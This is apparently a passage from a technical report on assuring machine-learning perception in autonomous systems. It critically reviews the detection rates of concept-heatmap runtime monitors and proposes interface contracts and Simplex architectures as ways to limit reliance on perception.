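High confidence requires a lot of data. A finite bound for region i requires at least 1/αᵢ − 1 runs. If seven regions share the failure probability α equally, each region's bound needs at least 139 runs when α is 5%, and about seven million when α is one in a million.

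### Concept heatmaps

The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) argues that finding and removing faults before deployment is often not enough for systems that rely on learned perception, and describes monitors that check perception during operation. Some monitors estimate the size of the error. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023), for example, a learned function estimates the likely error from the perceived value so the controller can compensate for it.

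Hu and colleagues use concepts for this purpose, with the same ResNet18, CLIP model and affine map as in the running example. They arrange the 324 comparisons between the 18 concepts in a square grid, called a semantic heatmap. Each cell stands for the strength predicate "row concept > column concept". They use several versions:

- A single-input heatmap has a 1 in each cell whose predicate is true for the image and a 0 in the others.
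- A summary heatmap gives the share of a group of images for which each predicate is true.
- A differential heatmap gives the absolute difference between two heatmaps, cell by cell.
- A binarised heatmap replaces each share in a summary heatmap with 1 if it reaches a threshold and with 0 otherwise.

The heatmaps can help explain why the network makes mistakes. Hu and colleagues first divide the mistakes into encoder errors and head errors, using CLIP's classification of the translated embedding, as described earlier. CLIP correctly classified 145 of the 163 test images that the ResNet18 misclassified. Of those 145, they counted 61 (42%) as encoder errors and 84 (58%) as head errors. A PGD attack that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 reduced the network's accuracy to zero, and 93% of the resulting mistakes counted as encoder errors.

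To check the method, they damaged the network on purpose by randomising some of its weights:

| Damaged part | Classified as encoder errors | Classified as head errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in every convolutional layer of the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| One block of the encoder (residual block 3) | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The first two results are convincing, but in the last row the method attributed 72% of the errors to the head although the damage was in the encoder. A likely reason is that it counts an error as a head error whenever CLIP can still recover the right class. The ResNet18's head may misclassify a slightly damaged embedding that CLIP's classifier still gets right. The 58% share of head errors among ordinary mistakes may therefore be too high. Errors in the affine map would have the opposite effect, so the true share could be higher or lower than 58%.

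Hu and colleagues then looked for the concepts behind the errors on trucks. The network misclassified 28 of 502 truck images, and the method counted 8 as encoder errors and 14 as head errors. The average difference from correctly classified trucks, over all 324 predicates, was 0.115 for the encoder errors and 0.077 for the head errors. Their explanation is that heatmaps describe the encoder's output, which should be normal when only the head is wrong. But random variation alone would make the differences about 1.3 times as large for 8 images as for 14, and the observed ratio is 1.5. The individual predicates are more informative. Among the 72 relevant to trucks, ten differed by 0.25 to 0.45 for encoder errors, and eight of these involved wheels or text. This gives developers something specific to look for when they collect new training images.

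### Detecting errors during operation

For each class, Hu and colleagues build one binarised heatmap from normal, correctly classified images and another from attacked images that the network assigns to that class. They compare each new image's heatmap with both. Similarity is the number of predicates marked 1 in both heatmaps being compared, divided by the number marked 1 in at least one. The monitor raises an alarm if the new image's heatmap is more similar to the attacked heatmap than to the normal one. To detect ordinary mistakes, they replace the attacked heatmap with one built from misclassified images.

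The monitor needs only the ResNet18's embedding, the affine map and the stored heatmaps. Running CLIP alongside the network would also catch mistakes, but Hu and colleagues consider it too slow to use during operation.

The heatmaps were built from three-quarters of the test images, and the monitor was tested on the rest. FAB and FGSM are other ways to generate attacks. L∞ attacks limit the change to each pixel value, and L2 attacks limit the combined size of all the changes.

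| Type of error | Errors detected | Normal images passed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 67.8% | 79.2% |
| FAB, L∞ | 68.3% | 95.0% |
| FGSM, L∞ | 74.0% | 94.3% |
| PGD, L2 | 9.7% | 91.7% |
| Mixture of attacks | 63.1% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary misclassifications | 16.3% | 95.1% |

The paper gives a detection accuracy of about 80% for both attacks and misclassifications. This fits the average of the two columns for the L∞ attacks, but no attack had a detection rate above 74%. The low figure for L2 attacks matters less because those attacks applied the same 8/255 limit to the combined change, which is so small that the network still classified 96.3% of the attacked images correctly.

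The figures for ordinary misclassifications are inconsistent. The total is 16.3%, but the class rates range from 50% to 100%, and an average cannot be lower than all its parts. The total may come from a different calculation. The class rates are also very uncertain, because a quarter of 163 mistakes is only about 41 images, or four per class. The 80% for trucks may therefore mean four out of five, which has a 95% confidence interval of 38% to 96%. The monitor also raised false alarms on 39% of correctly classified trucks and 92% of correctly classified equines. The researchers chose the binarising threshold that gave the highest detection accuracy, so performance on new images may be lower.

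Hu and colleagues report that their version of CLIP classified only 14.8% of images correctly when the brightness changed. CLIP would therefore be a poor reference for deciding which concepts the network should recognise when a car drives into a tunnel.

### What a missed fifth means

Even a monitor that really detected 80% of errors would leave a large gap in a safety argument. Suppose it also passes 80% of correctly classified images. The first row of the table applies these rates to the 5,000 test images, and the second uses the totals that Hu and colleagues report for misclassifications.

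| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on both | 130 | 33 | 967 | 12% |
| Reported totals | 27 | 136 | 237 | 10% |

In the first case, the share of images with an undetected error falls from 3.3% to 0.7%, a fivefold improvement. If the system needs a thousandfold improvement, other safeguards have to provide the remaining factor of 200. Also, nearly nine out of ten alarms would be false. A car that braked at every alarm would be a hazard in traffic, and a driver who received so many false warnings would probably start to ignore them.

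Adding a second monitor helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Two monitors that each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4% if their misses were independent. If both use the ResNet18's embedding, they will tend to miss errors on the same images, because neither can detect what the encoder has lost. Checking several video frames has the same limitation, since a truck that the network misreads in one frame is likely to look much the same in the next.

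Detection rates for attacks are even less suitable for a safety argument. The attacks in the study were designed to fool only the classifier. An attacker who knows how the monitor works can look for images it misses, and the rate measured on ordinary attacks would not apply to that attacker.

### Moving assurance to the interfaces

Because neither proofs nor monitors can make perception fully reliable, some researchers want to limit how much the rest of the system depends on it. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues set out a research agenda for this. They argue that assurance should shift from evaluating models to checking the whole system, and that engineers should concentrate proofs on parts whose correctness they can state precisely, most importantly the interfaces between components.

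A perception model today might output only that it has detected a pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues want it to also output the evidence for the detection, where and for how long the result is valid, how uncertain it is, and the conditions under which it is reliable. If those conditions do not hold, the model should output "unknown". A contract would record what each component assumes and what it guarantees. They cite the conformal bounds and scenario models described above as ways to express such guarantees. If a new version of a component keeps the same contract, engineers may not have to verify the whole system again.

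For operation, they propose a Simplex architecture, an established design with two controllers. A capable learned controller normally drives the vehicle, and a monitor checks whether the controller's assumptions still hold. If any fails, a simpler, verified controller takes over and, for example, brakes or keeps a drone hovering. The system can also block individual commands without switching controllers.

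In this design, the learned controller does not have to be perfect, but the monitor has to detect its failures. At the detection rates in the heatmap study, the system would often switch to the safe controller too late or not at all. The safe controller may also depend on perception. For example, emergency braking for a pedestrian requires a sensor to detect them, and if both controllers use the same camera and encoder, both can miss the same person.

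Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that if perception leaves a pedestrian out of the scene description, all later reasoning can be formally correct and still be wrong about the real world. They call this the neural-symbolic-physical assurance gap and describe closing it as an open research problem. Their agenda proposes how to organise the evidence but contains no experiments, so it does not show that the approach works.

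They also recommend keeping proofs, test results and statistical estimates separate instead of combining them into one confidence score, because each depends on different assumptions. Anyone making a safety claim should name the evidence behind it and the conditions under which that evidence remains valid. They list linking formal results to the safety standards for cars, robots and industrial systems as one of the tasks that still need research.

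In the crosswind example, suppose the position came from a perception model and the manufacturer fitted a new camera. The proof about the road, the wind and the controller would still hold as long as the position error stayed within 0.25 metres. But engineers would have to repeat the measurements behind that figure with the new camera, in every condition in which the car is allowed to drive.
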